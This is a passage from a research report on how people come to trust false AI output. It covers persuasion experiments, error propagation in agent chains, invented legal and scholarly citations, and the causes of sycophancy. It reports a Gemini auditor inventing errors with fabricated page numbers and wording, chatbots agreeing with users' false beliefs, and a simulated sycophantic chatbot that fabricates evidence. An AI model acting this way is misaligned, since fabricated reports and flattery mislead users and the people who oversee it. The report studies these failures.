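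In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people each answered nine questions about short news and history videos over three rounds. Some had only the videos, while others also had an AI assistant that could process them. For one group, the assistant began giving false answers in the third round. Confidence barely changed, averaging about 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

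A possible reason for the different results is that people who are already confident have little room to become more so:

| Task | Confidence without AI | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Film details, unpaid (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 29.6 out of 100 | 75.9 |
| Puzzles, first experiment (Shaw and Nave) | 65.3 out of 100 | 77.0 |
| Puzzles, third experiment (Shaw and Nave) | 77.5 out of 100 | 82.2 |
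| Video questions (Møller and colleagues) | about 4.5 out of 5 | about 4.5 |

The tasks differ in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds, AI advice raises people's confidence most when they know least and are least able to spot a mistake.

The video study is evidence against the idea that AI help always raises confidence, but it also suggests that people may not notice when they have been misled. In the third round, participants who had the false assistant and had not watched the relevant part of the video answered only about 20% of the questions correctly. People who had neither watched that part nor had an assistant scored 29 to 32 percentage points higher, yet the two groups were about equally confident.

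*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to search for information, describes similar findings by Mayerhofer and colleagues. People who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several thought the chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

### Repeated advice and feedback

In a spiral, the user returns to the same source many times, so it matters whether people learn that a source is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

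In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. It was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the main measure was how often participants then switched to its answer.

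In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. An adviser that had been wrong four times persuaded them 61% of the time, compared with 95% for one that had been right four times. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the adviser that had been wrong persuaded them 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the one that had been right.

In both experiments, participants had been very unsure about the last question, so persuasion was easy. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. Even so, in the first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average.

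The third experiment set a harder test. The last question was the one each participant had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Chance switching would be under 3%. Among the 203 students who had conversations, the adviser succeeded this often:

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
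|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could have been due to chance. With feedback, students became much more resistant to the adviser that had been wrong. But feedback also made the adviser that had been right more persuasive when it next made a false claim. Learning that a source has a good record is useful on average, but it makes people more likely to accept the source's mistakes. The participants in the video study were in a similar position, since the assistant that misled them in the third round had helped them in the first two.

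In the third experiment, another 217 students saw a single line naming an answer instead of having a conversation. Among students who got no feedback and were always given wrong answers, the line persuaded 16% and the conversation persuaded 48%. People are therefore much more likely to accept a false claim when they can ask questions and get a fluent defence of it than when they only read it.

Participants noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, those whose adviser was always wrong rated it as making more mistakes than those with the reliable adviser did (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed its advice just as often. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer occasionally, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

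The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants were adults recruited online, and they received feedback throughout. Across all conversations, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, but some had agreed with the adviser from the start. Among those who disagreed with the adviser in their first conversation, before the AI had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls with evidence of errors, rather than building up with evidence of success.

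An adviser told to argue for falsehoods may defend them more persistently than a chatbot that has made an honest mistake. The results without feedback are more relevant to hallucination spirals because, by definition, no independent evidence for the claim arrives during a spiral, and evidence against it may not arrive either. Jones and colleagues add that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice often comes late, and that the outcome may have many other causes.

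### Paying people to be right

People in experiments may follow advice because they have little reason to care about the answer. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, one group received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. They also followed right answers slightly more often than the other group (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

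That experiment gave the same people both money and feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. Marcoccia and colleagues paid people without telling them whether their answers were right. Participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among participants with AI, payment raised accuracy from 10% to 17% in one experiment, from 11% to 16% in another, and from 7% to 14% in a third, where advice appeared automatically. Even with payment, their accuracy stayed well below the 27% to 33% that paid participants reached without AI.

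Participants with AI also remained reluctant to say "I don't know" when they were paid. They declined to answer between 2% and 8% of the questions, while paid participants without AI declined between 21% and 41%. When participants could choose whether to consult the AI, payment made them consult it slightly less often, for example on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3.

This and the results of Jones and colleagues, who gave feedback but paid nothing for accuracy, suggest that feedback did more than money to make Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers. But the tasks and the sums were different, and larger rewards might do more. Time pressure seems to matter less than feedback or money. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit on each puzzle reduced accuracy, but participants followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

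### Who checks

Some people in every experiment rejected the wrong answers. In the video study, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video for 7.9% of answers about short videos and 9.9% of answers about longer ones. When the assistant became unreliable, these shares rose to 15.7% and 13.8%, so some participants evidently became suspicious. But checking was unusually easy in this study, because the videos were on the same screen and none was longer than five minutes.

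*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied how people behave when they accept a chatbot's errors. The researchers inserted plausible misinformation into its replies while people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, then examined how much of it affected their final work. The study had 77 participants, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review that covers it. Those who accepted the most misinformation tended to skip reading the task carefully, go back to the chatbot repeatedly and copy whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over a false statement but then accepted it.

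Errors that arise naturally are harder to study, because nobody knows how many a person missed. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognise hallucinations. Of the 96 usable comments, 46% described some form of checking. About 70% of those described checking outside the model, such as by consulting lecture slides or running the code, and the rest described asking the same model again. Outside checks therefore appeared in only about a third of all comments (0.46 × 0.70). These figures are shares of comments, not students, and rely on students' own accounts of what they do.

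The other comments mostly described judging a reply by how it reads. Students became suspicious when it was illogical, contradictory, too general or too long. This can catch errors that look odd, but a hallucination is by definition fluent. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbots' answers became worse at recognising errors as the answers became more plausible and better written.

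### Professionals

In the clearest experiment, expertise only partly protected professionals from accepting wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

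The experiment compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so the drop combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. The suggestions were also only categories, and no language model produced them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a comparison with unaided work. Right advice helped greatly, while wrong advice lowered the professionals' accuracy below what they achieved without advice.

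*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The less experienced physicians lost much of that benefit when the model's answers were biased.

Professionals sometimes use AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without one, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had it either did not get its best answers or did not use them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real clinics, staff seldom used AI-drafted replies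 to patients and nearly always needed to edit the drafts.

The best results come from doctors checking notes of their own consultations. *For the record*, a review of software that records and writes up medical appointments, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to notice, because the reviewer has to think of what is missing. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK general practitioners who use such software, 44% said they find errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, which doesn't include errors they missed. About 41% said they correct nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they correct a tenth of it or less.

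The difference between the radiologists and the doctors reviewing notes may have more to do with what each can compare the output to than with skill. A doctor who reviews a note was in the room and remembers what the patient said. A radiologist who gets a wrong suggestion has only the image, which is open to interpretation. Someone developing a new theory with a chatbot has even less to check the output against, since perhaps nobody knows the facts that would expose an error.

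### From experiments to daily use

The advisers in these experiments were wrong far more often than current products are on ordinary questions. Marcoccia and colleagues gave their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

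It makes sense to follow a source that is usually right, and the participants had no particular reason to think that these chatbots were worse than the ones they knew. Someone who can solve 46% of a set of puzzles alone will do much better by copying every answer from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. If researchers measured only how she responds to the chatbot's wrong answers, they would find that she accepts 100% of them, even though copying is a good policy.

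The share of false statements that people accept differs from the share of accepted statements that are false, which also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 1,000 questions and accepts its answers at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 79.8% for wrong answers and 92.7% for right ones. If the chatbot is wrong half the time, she accepts 399 of the 500 wrong answers and about 464 of the 500 right ones, so 46% of the answers she accepts are false. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, she accepts about 80 wrong answers and 834 right ones, so 9% of the answers she accepts are false.

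| Chatbot's error rate | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 399 | 464 | 46% |
| 30% | 239 | 649 | 27% |
| 10% | 80 | 834 | 9% |
| 1.5% | 12 | 913 | 1.3% |

She accepts four out of five wrong answers in every row. The 30% row matches the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search on HalluHard's deliberately difficult questions. The 1.5% row is close to a rate reported in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences of AI-generated clinical notes, and 1.47% were hallucinations. The clinicians judged 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

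The table also shows that her protection from errors comes almost entirely from the chatbot being right, with little from her own judgement. If she accepted every answer, the last column would equal the first, so her judgement reduces the share of errors only from 50% to 46%, or from 10% to 9%. With the acceptance rates of Shaw and Nave's paid participants, who also got feedback, the 9% would fall to 6.5%.

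A more accurate chatbot makes fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, advisers that had been right four times in a row persuaded participants of a false answer 96% of the time. The calculation doesn't account for this possible effect because it uses the same acceptance rate for wrong answers whatever the chatbot's record.

A product's average error rate can also be misleading for the conversations in which spirals are likely. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia will almost always get a correct answer. The teacher asked for evidence about her daylight framework, which no reliable text had been written about. Her conversation may belong in one of the upper rows even if the chatbot is very accurate overall.

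Even a low rate of false sentences adds up over a long conversation. If 1.47% of sentences are false and a reader accepts 79.8% of those, she will accept about 1.2 false sentences in every 100 she reads.

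## How errors survive into finished documents

When a report is based on a false sentence from a chatbot, the person who accepted the sentence can go back to the conversation and see where it came from, but later readers usually can't. People and programs summarise, recalculate and rephrase text, and each rewrite can remove the details a reader would need to check the original claim.

### From a number to a narrative

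In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this process in a chain of four AI agents that produce financial reports. A Researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst agent calculates changes and ratios, a Writer agent describes the results in 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer agent checks the text for consistency. Each later agent receives only the text from the agent before it, so only the Researcher sees the filings.

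Their example starts with a false figure for Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was $63.1 billion but which the Researcher reports as $71.2 billion. At this stage, anyone with the filing could find the error by comparing two numbers. The Analyst then calculates that costs rose by 8.3% over the year. To check this, a reader would need both years' costs and would have to redo the calculation. The Writer turns the increase into "significant cost headwinds" and attributes it to supply chain disruptions, which adds an explanation for the false number. The Reviewer can check only whether the prose is consistent, which it is, and approves the report as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

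Singh and Pawar's experiment used 140 questions about real company filings. After the Researcher agent had finished, a program altered two or three numbers for each question, planting 346 errors in total. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, compared with 12.8% in the Boeing example, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar then checked each agent's output for the errors. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to any sources, flagged claims that seemed suspicious, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct data.

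| Output examined | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came when numbers were turned into calculations and when those calculations were written up as prose. In the final reports, both methods missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%).

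Some of the decline may have a harmless cause. In a later experiment with a similar chain and no checks, only 61% of the planted numbers were still in the final report. The Writer presumably left some of them out to keep the report short. An error that is completely gone from the text can't mislead readers, but the table would still count it as undetected. In other cases, the number may have disappeared while a percentage or sentence based on it remained, which is the danger Singh and Pawar have in mind. Their detection rates don't distinguish between these cases.

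Even a better auditor misses some errors. Singh and Pawar gave several models the Researcher's output, where the errors were still plain numbers, and the best of them, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0%. The models were worse at catching errors in dollar amounts than in percentages, because a cost that is off by several billion dollars can look normal for a company of Boeing's size. Without the filing, a model has little basis for telling whether $63.1 billion or $71.2 billion is correct.

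### Checking at each handoff

Singh and Pawar then tested whether the timing of checks matters. They ran the chain with no checks, with one check after the last agent, and with a check at each of the three handoffs between agents. Each check was a program that compared numbers with the correct data.

| | No check | One check at the end | A check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
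| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

This comparison exaggerates the value of checking early. The handoff checks passed corrections to the next agent, but the final check could only flag errors because no agent came after it. In an office, someone who received a flagged report could send it back or look up the number. A fairer test would have allowed this after the final check.

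The quality ratings show why such errors are easy to miss. The evaluator rated the reports for internal consistency without seeing the filings, and gave the most accurate set the lowest rating. In about a third of the cases where a handoff check caught an error, the next agent deleted the false number without adding the correct one, which left a gap in the report. A reader who judges a report by its consistency would prefer the version with the false number.

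Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for how many errors survive. An error has to escape every check, so they multiply the chances of escape, which they put at 24.6% after the Researcher, 48.3% after the Analyst and 89.3% after the Writer:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The formula predicts that 10.6% of errors survive, but the measured rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding and format changes, such as writing "$71.2 billion" as "71.2B".

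A deeper problem is that the formula treats the checks as independent. If they were, the three together would have caught 89% of the errors. They caught 76.9%, barely more than the 75.4% that the first caught alone, so the later checks mostly flagged the same errors again. The last check's 89.3% miss rate also overstates how hard it is to spot a false number in prose. Only 24.6% of the planted numbers were still in the text when that check ran. It caught 10.7% of the original total, or more than two-fifths of those that remained.

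The results still favour checking a number before anyone calculates with it, because the first check caught nearly all the errors that were ever caught. But the experiment covers only planted numerical errors in one field, where every number could be compared with a correct figure. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody tested errors smaller than 5%. The experiment supports the premise that models build on errors, as the snowballing experiments do for a single conversation, but it had no human readers, so it can't show that anyone became more confident.

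### Asking a model to check

Someone without time to check a finished document may ask a model to do it. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) tested this by inserting three errors into each of a set of academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "deteriorations" for "improvements") and an absurdity (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of these papers.

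The model found three of six errors when it received one paper at a time, and 18 of 30 across a batch of three papers and a batch of seven. In six batches of eight papers each, it found four of 144. It didn't report any difficulty with these batches. It listed errors that were in none of the papers, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", and gave a page number, the supposed original wording and a reason for each. The invented errors were the kind the researchers had asked it to find. In one paper that contained "volcano dance", it reported "disco dance".

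Batch size is unlikely to explain this result, which Parekh and colleagues describe as a collapse under a heavier workload. The model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven papers, and one more paper should not have made so much difference. The researchers supplied every paper as a web address and acknowledge that the model may have failed to open some. They also ran each test only once, with a single model, so the 2.8% success rate in the larger batches is weak evidence of how well models audit text they have read.

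Whether the model was overloaded or never opened the papers, though, the user gets a detailed audit with nothing in it to show that the findings are invented. She could expose them by searching each document for the words the audit attributes to it.

### Invented cases in court

Outside the laboratory, invented references are among the easiest hallucinations to count, because a court case or journal article either exists or doesn't. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a judge fined lawyers $5,000 in 2023 for citing invented cases.

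Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain AI hallucinations. It held 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* on 23 November 2026. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. A case reaches him only if a court writes about it, usually after someone has looked up a citation and failed to find it.

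The count therefore leaves out every invented case that nobody looked up, and any that never led to a written decision. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre that analysed the American cases, describes a hearing at which judges questioned a lawyer about hallucinations in his brief. It left the matter out of its analysis because the court had not yet issued an opinion. Coverage also depends on access to court records, which is better in the United States than in many other countries.

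Some entries may not involve AI. Charlotin's entry for a British immigration case, *R (Munir)*, lists the use of AI as "implied" and records one fabricated case and four real ones that the lawyer misrepresented. A separate British collection reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that this collection mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents. Lee provisionally classified the responsible party as self-represented in 64 of the 100. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that self-represented parties also account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database.

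The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by the time of Robert's article. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but it may be smaller than it looks because cases can reach the database late. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database held only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin has since added about 230 older cases, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

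Nobody can turn these numbers into an error rate without knowing how many filings were prepared with AI and how many of those were checked. Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may well be right about the cases that courts notice, given how many documents courts receive.

### Invented references in journals

Scholarly references are easier to survey because researchers can compare them with indexes of published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched for each cited title in several databases, including Google Scholar.

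Some titles failed to match even before language models spread, usually because of a typing error or an obscure source. Zhao and colleagues used that earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted the rise above it as hallucinations. By August 2025, this excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences, law and humanities. The projected total for 2025 was 146,932 invented references.

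The method produces a total without identifying which references are invented, and it assumes that nothing else made unmatched titles more common. Zhao and colleagues support that assumption by showing that the excess was larger in papers and subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing. They also found that review catches few invented references. About 79% got past arXiv's moderators. When bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references remained.

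Topaz and colleagues, in a study for *The Lancet*, tried instead to identify individual invented references. They found 4,046 in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. A program searched four databases for each reference. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the program's precision as 91%, so about one in 11 of the references it flagged may have been genuine. Topaz and colleagues add that invented references can also come from deliberate misconduct and from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research.

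The two studies' estimates of how common the problem is differ by a factor of more than 40. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 14 invented references per 100 papers. Topaz and colleagues' figures for 2025 imply about 0.3 per 100 papers. Topaz and colleagues filtered out doubtful cases, so they must have missed some invented references, while Zhao and colleagues may have counted some references that failed to match for other reasons. The steep rise is much better established than the level, because the two studies used different methods and both found it.

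Software that checks citations can greatly overcount invented ones. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. After a reader's question, he checked again and withdrew the result in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). His program had read the citations from PDF files, where missing spaces joined article identifiers to the next word and pieces of tables looked like references. When he used the papers' source files, he found 13 invented references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations he had originally labelled as phantoms was invented. Zhao and colleagues' baseline should cancel out such errors, but only if the errors stayed equally common over the years.

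Smaller surveys that check references by hand also find increases. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all the papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained an invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 were invented, in 14 papers. At one conference in that field, the number of invented references found rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Checking by hand makes each identified case more reliable, but the researchers counted only cases they could prove, so they probably missed others.

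Invented references survive partly because they can pass a quick check. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* describes a test in which GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references on mental health. GPT-4o gave 33 of the invented references a DOI, an article's permanent identifier, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. An author who only checks that the link works would accept all 21. Two of the invented references that İlter found even carried the correct identifier of the real paper they resembled. One of these cited a paper on a technique called Self-Refine, but with invented authors and a longer title.

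People sometimes discover invented references by accident. Retraction Watch, a site that reports on problems in published research, describes a librarian who could not find several recent articles that a reader had requested. She checked the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles. All the requests came from the reference list of one medical paper, and 12 of its 14 references did not exist. Naddaf and Quill report in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received an alert that a dental journal had cited his work. He didn't recognise the title, which resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

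All of these studies look for cited works that do not exist, so they miss citations of real works that do not support the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider such citations more common and harder to detect. HalluHard's results for web search showed the same pattern.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025, a White House commission published the "Make America Healthy Again" report, which cited sources that did not exist. Officials first called the problem "formatting issues" and then released a revised version, as Haber recounts in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*. The evidence that AI was responsible is circumstantial. Experts told *The Washington Post* that patterns in the citations were consistent with AI-generated text.

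Outsiders examined this report closely because it was prominent and politically contentious. Most government documents get far less attention, and there is no survey, like those of journal articles, of how many contain invented sources. The case shows that invented sources can get through the preparation of a White House report, but not how often this happens.

Correcting a reference list also doesn't show that a paper's conclusions ever depended on its sources. When 12 references in the medical paper turned out to be invented, its author said she had submitted the wrong list by mistake. She sent Retraction Watch a replacement that contained more non-existent works, and then a third list in which the references were real. If an author can replace the references without changing the text, readers should doubt that the text was based on either set.

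### Missed errors and spirals

Most of these examples are probably missed errors rather than spirals. A lawyer can copy an invented case into a brief, or a researcher can let a model fill in a reference list the night before a deadline, without becoming more confident in the claims. Nobody outside the commission knows whether the White House report's conclusions came before its invented studies.

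Repeating the mistake does not make it a spiral either. Masnick, on the technology blog Techdirt, describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, whose brief cited fake cases. Their corrected brief contained more fake cases. The lawyers may simply have failed to check the citations each time, without a model's replies having made them more confident in their argument.

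A finished document seldom shows whether an error was simply missed or came from a spiral. The brief shows what the lawyers filed, but not how sure they were before and after they consulted a model, or whether they asked it to confirm its own citations. The thousands of cases in Charlotin's database are therefore good evidence that people miss false output, consistent with the high acceptance rates in laboratory experiments, but weak evidence that their confidence rises.

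### When later work cites an invention

An invented reference could start a wider spiral if other authors cite it. Haber argues that such errors gain legitimacy each time someone reuses them, until they look like established knowledge. This argument is theoretical, and there is only a little evidence for it so far.

*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) examines the clearest example, a nonexistent education research paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Google Scholar cannot match a reference to any document, it may create an entry for the missing work and count citations to it. The entry looks much like one for a real paper that is not available online, so authors who find it may cite the paper without having read it. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) summarises a similar investigation by Ben Williamson into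 citations of an article he never wrote. Tay names Williamson as one of the supposed authors, so the two accounts probably concern the same paper and should count as one case.

The origin of that reference is uncertain. Some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Tay doubts whether those dates are reliable, but points out that people accidentally invented references long before chatbots, by misremembering titles or merging two papers into one. They also copied references without reading the papers. Tay cites a 2003 estimate that only about a fifth of authors who cite a paper have read the original.

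Zhao and colleagues found signs that this is happening more widely. In all four collections, a growing share of references matched no real publication but already appeared in the reference lists of other papers. Authors may have copied these references, although similar models could also have given two authors the same invented title. Zhao and colleagues' main estimate leaves out some of the most widely spread invented references, because they treated a title as genuine if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. İlter regards copying as an open question and suggests studying it by tracing the details of invented references. These often combine a title, authors and an identifier that no real paper shares, so the same combination in a later paper would be strong evidence of copying.

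Rewriting can bury a false cost, such as the Boeing figure, in a percentage or an explanation, but a copied reference usually keeps its invented title, which anyone can search for at any stage. However, the search may now turn up other papers that cite it. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the non-existent paper, it replied that the paper existed and gave a web page as the source. That page was from another journal, which had cited the invented paper. The model had searched the web and found a real page, but a user who took this as confirmation would have become more confident without any independent evidence.

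## How agreement can make a rational user certain

Chandra and colleagues argue that it is hard to discount the approval of a chatbot that approves of everything, and that even someone who follows the rules of probability perfectly can become certain of a falsehood by talking to one. Their argument that agreement raises confidence is mathematical and its users are simulated, so it shows what follows from a set of assumptions, not how people behave. It also assumes that chatbots lean toward what the user already thinks, for which there is separate evidence.

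### Why models agree

Sycophancy comes partly from training on human ratings. Raters compare replies to the same message, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how much people would like a reply. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, so it picks up any preference the raters have for agreement.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human raters prefer replies that agree with the user. They first found that five chatbots of the time readily backed down when challenged. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. They then had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of rated replies for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated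 how much each feature affected raters' preferences. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features. But its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

The same researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the reward model's bias toward sycophancy, because the researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts, while the corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the user's error usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Training Claude 2 with this reward model increased some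 forms of sycophancy, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes a model more agreeable. In the idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's score and β is how hard the developers push for high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time, every endorsement scores one point more than every correction, and β is 1. Training raises the odds of an endorsement from 0.43 to about 1.2, so the model endorses the belief 54% of the time. If corrections scored one point more instead, the rate would fall to 14%.

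Shapira and colleagues then used public reward models to score agreeing and correcting replies to questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As the calculation predicts, picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The researchers suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's misconception and so think the agreeing reply is correct.

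More recent work finds that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than this account implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used. In that collection, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in the second collection and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But on false moral or interpersonal claims, raters in the second collection favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while those in the third slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

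Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found two causes of inappropriate agreement that don't involve human raters. Some developers use a language model to grade replies. When the grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, a small model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. Putting a profile of the user just before the question also raised inappropriate agreement, by seven points on average across 14 models.

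*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes that models treat the user's stated belief as evidence and give it too much weight. On this view, sycophancy is an excess of a useful behavior, since a good assistant needs to adjust to what users tell it.

### The simulated conversation

Chandra and colleagues leave the causes of sycophancy aside and ask what a given amount of it does to a user. Their user wants to settle a true-or-false question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out at 50%. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. A conversation lasts 100 rounds, each with four steps:

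1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. Under the impartial rule, it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately. Under the sycophantic rule, it gives whatever reply will most increase her confidence in the opinion she just stated, and fabricates evidence if necessary.
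4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

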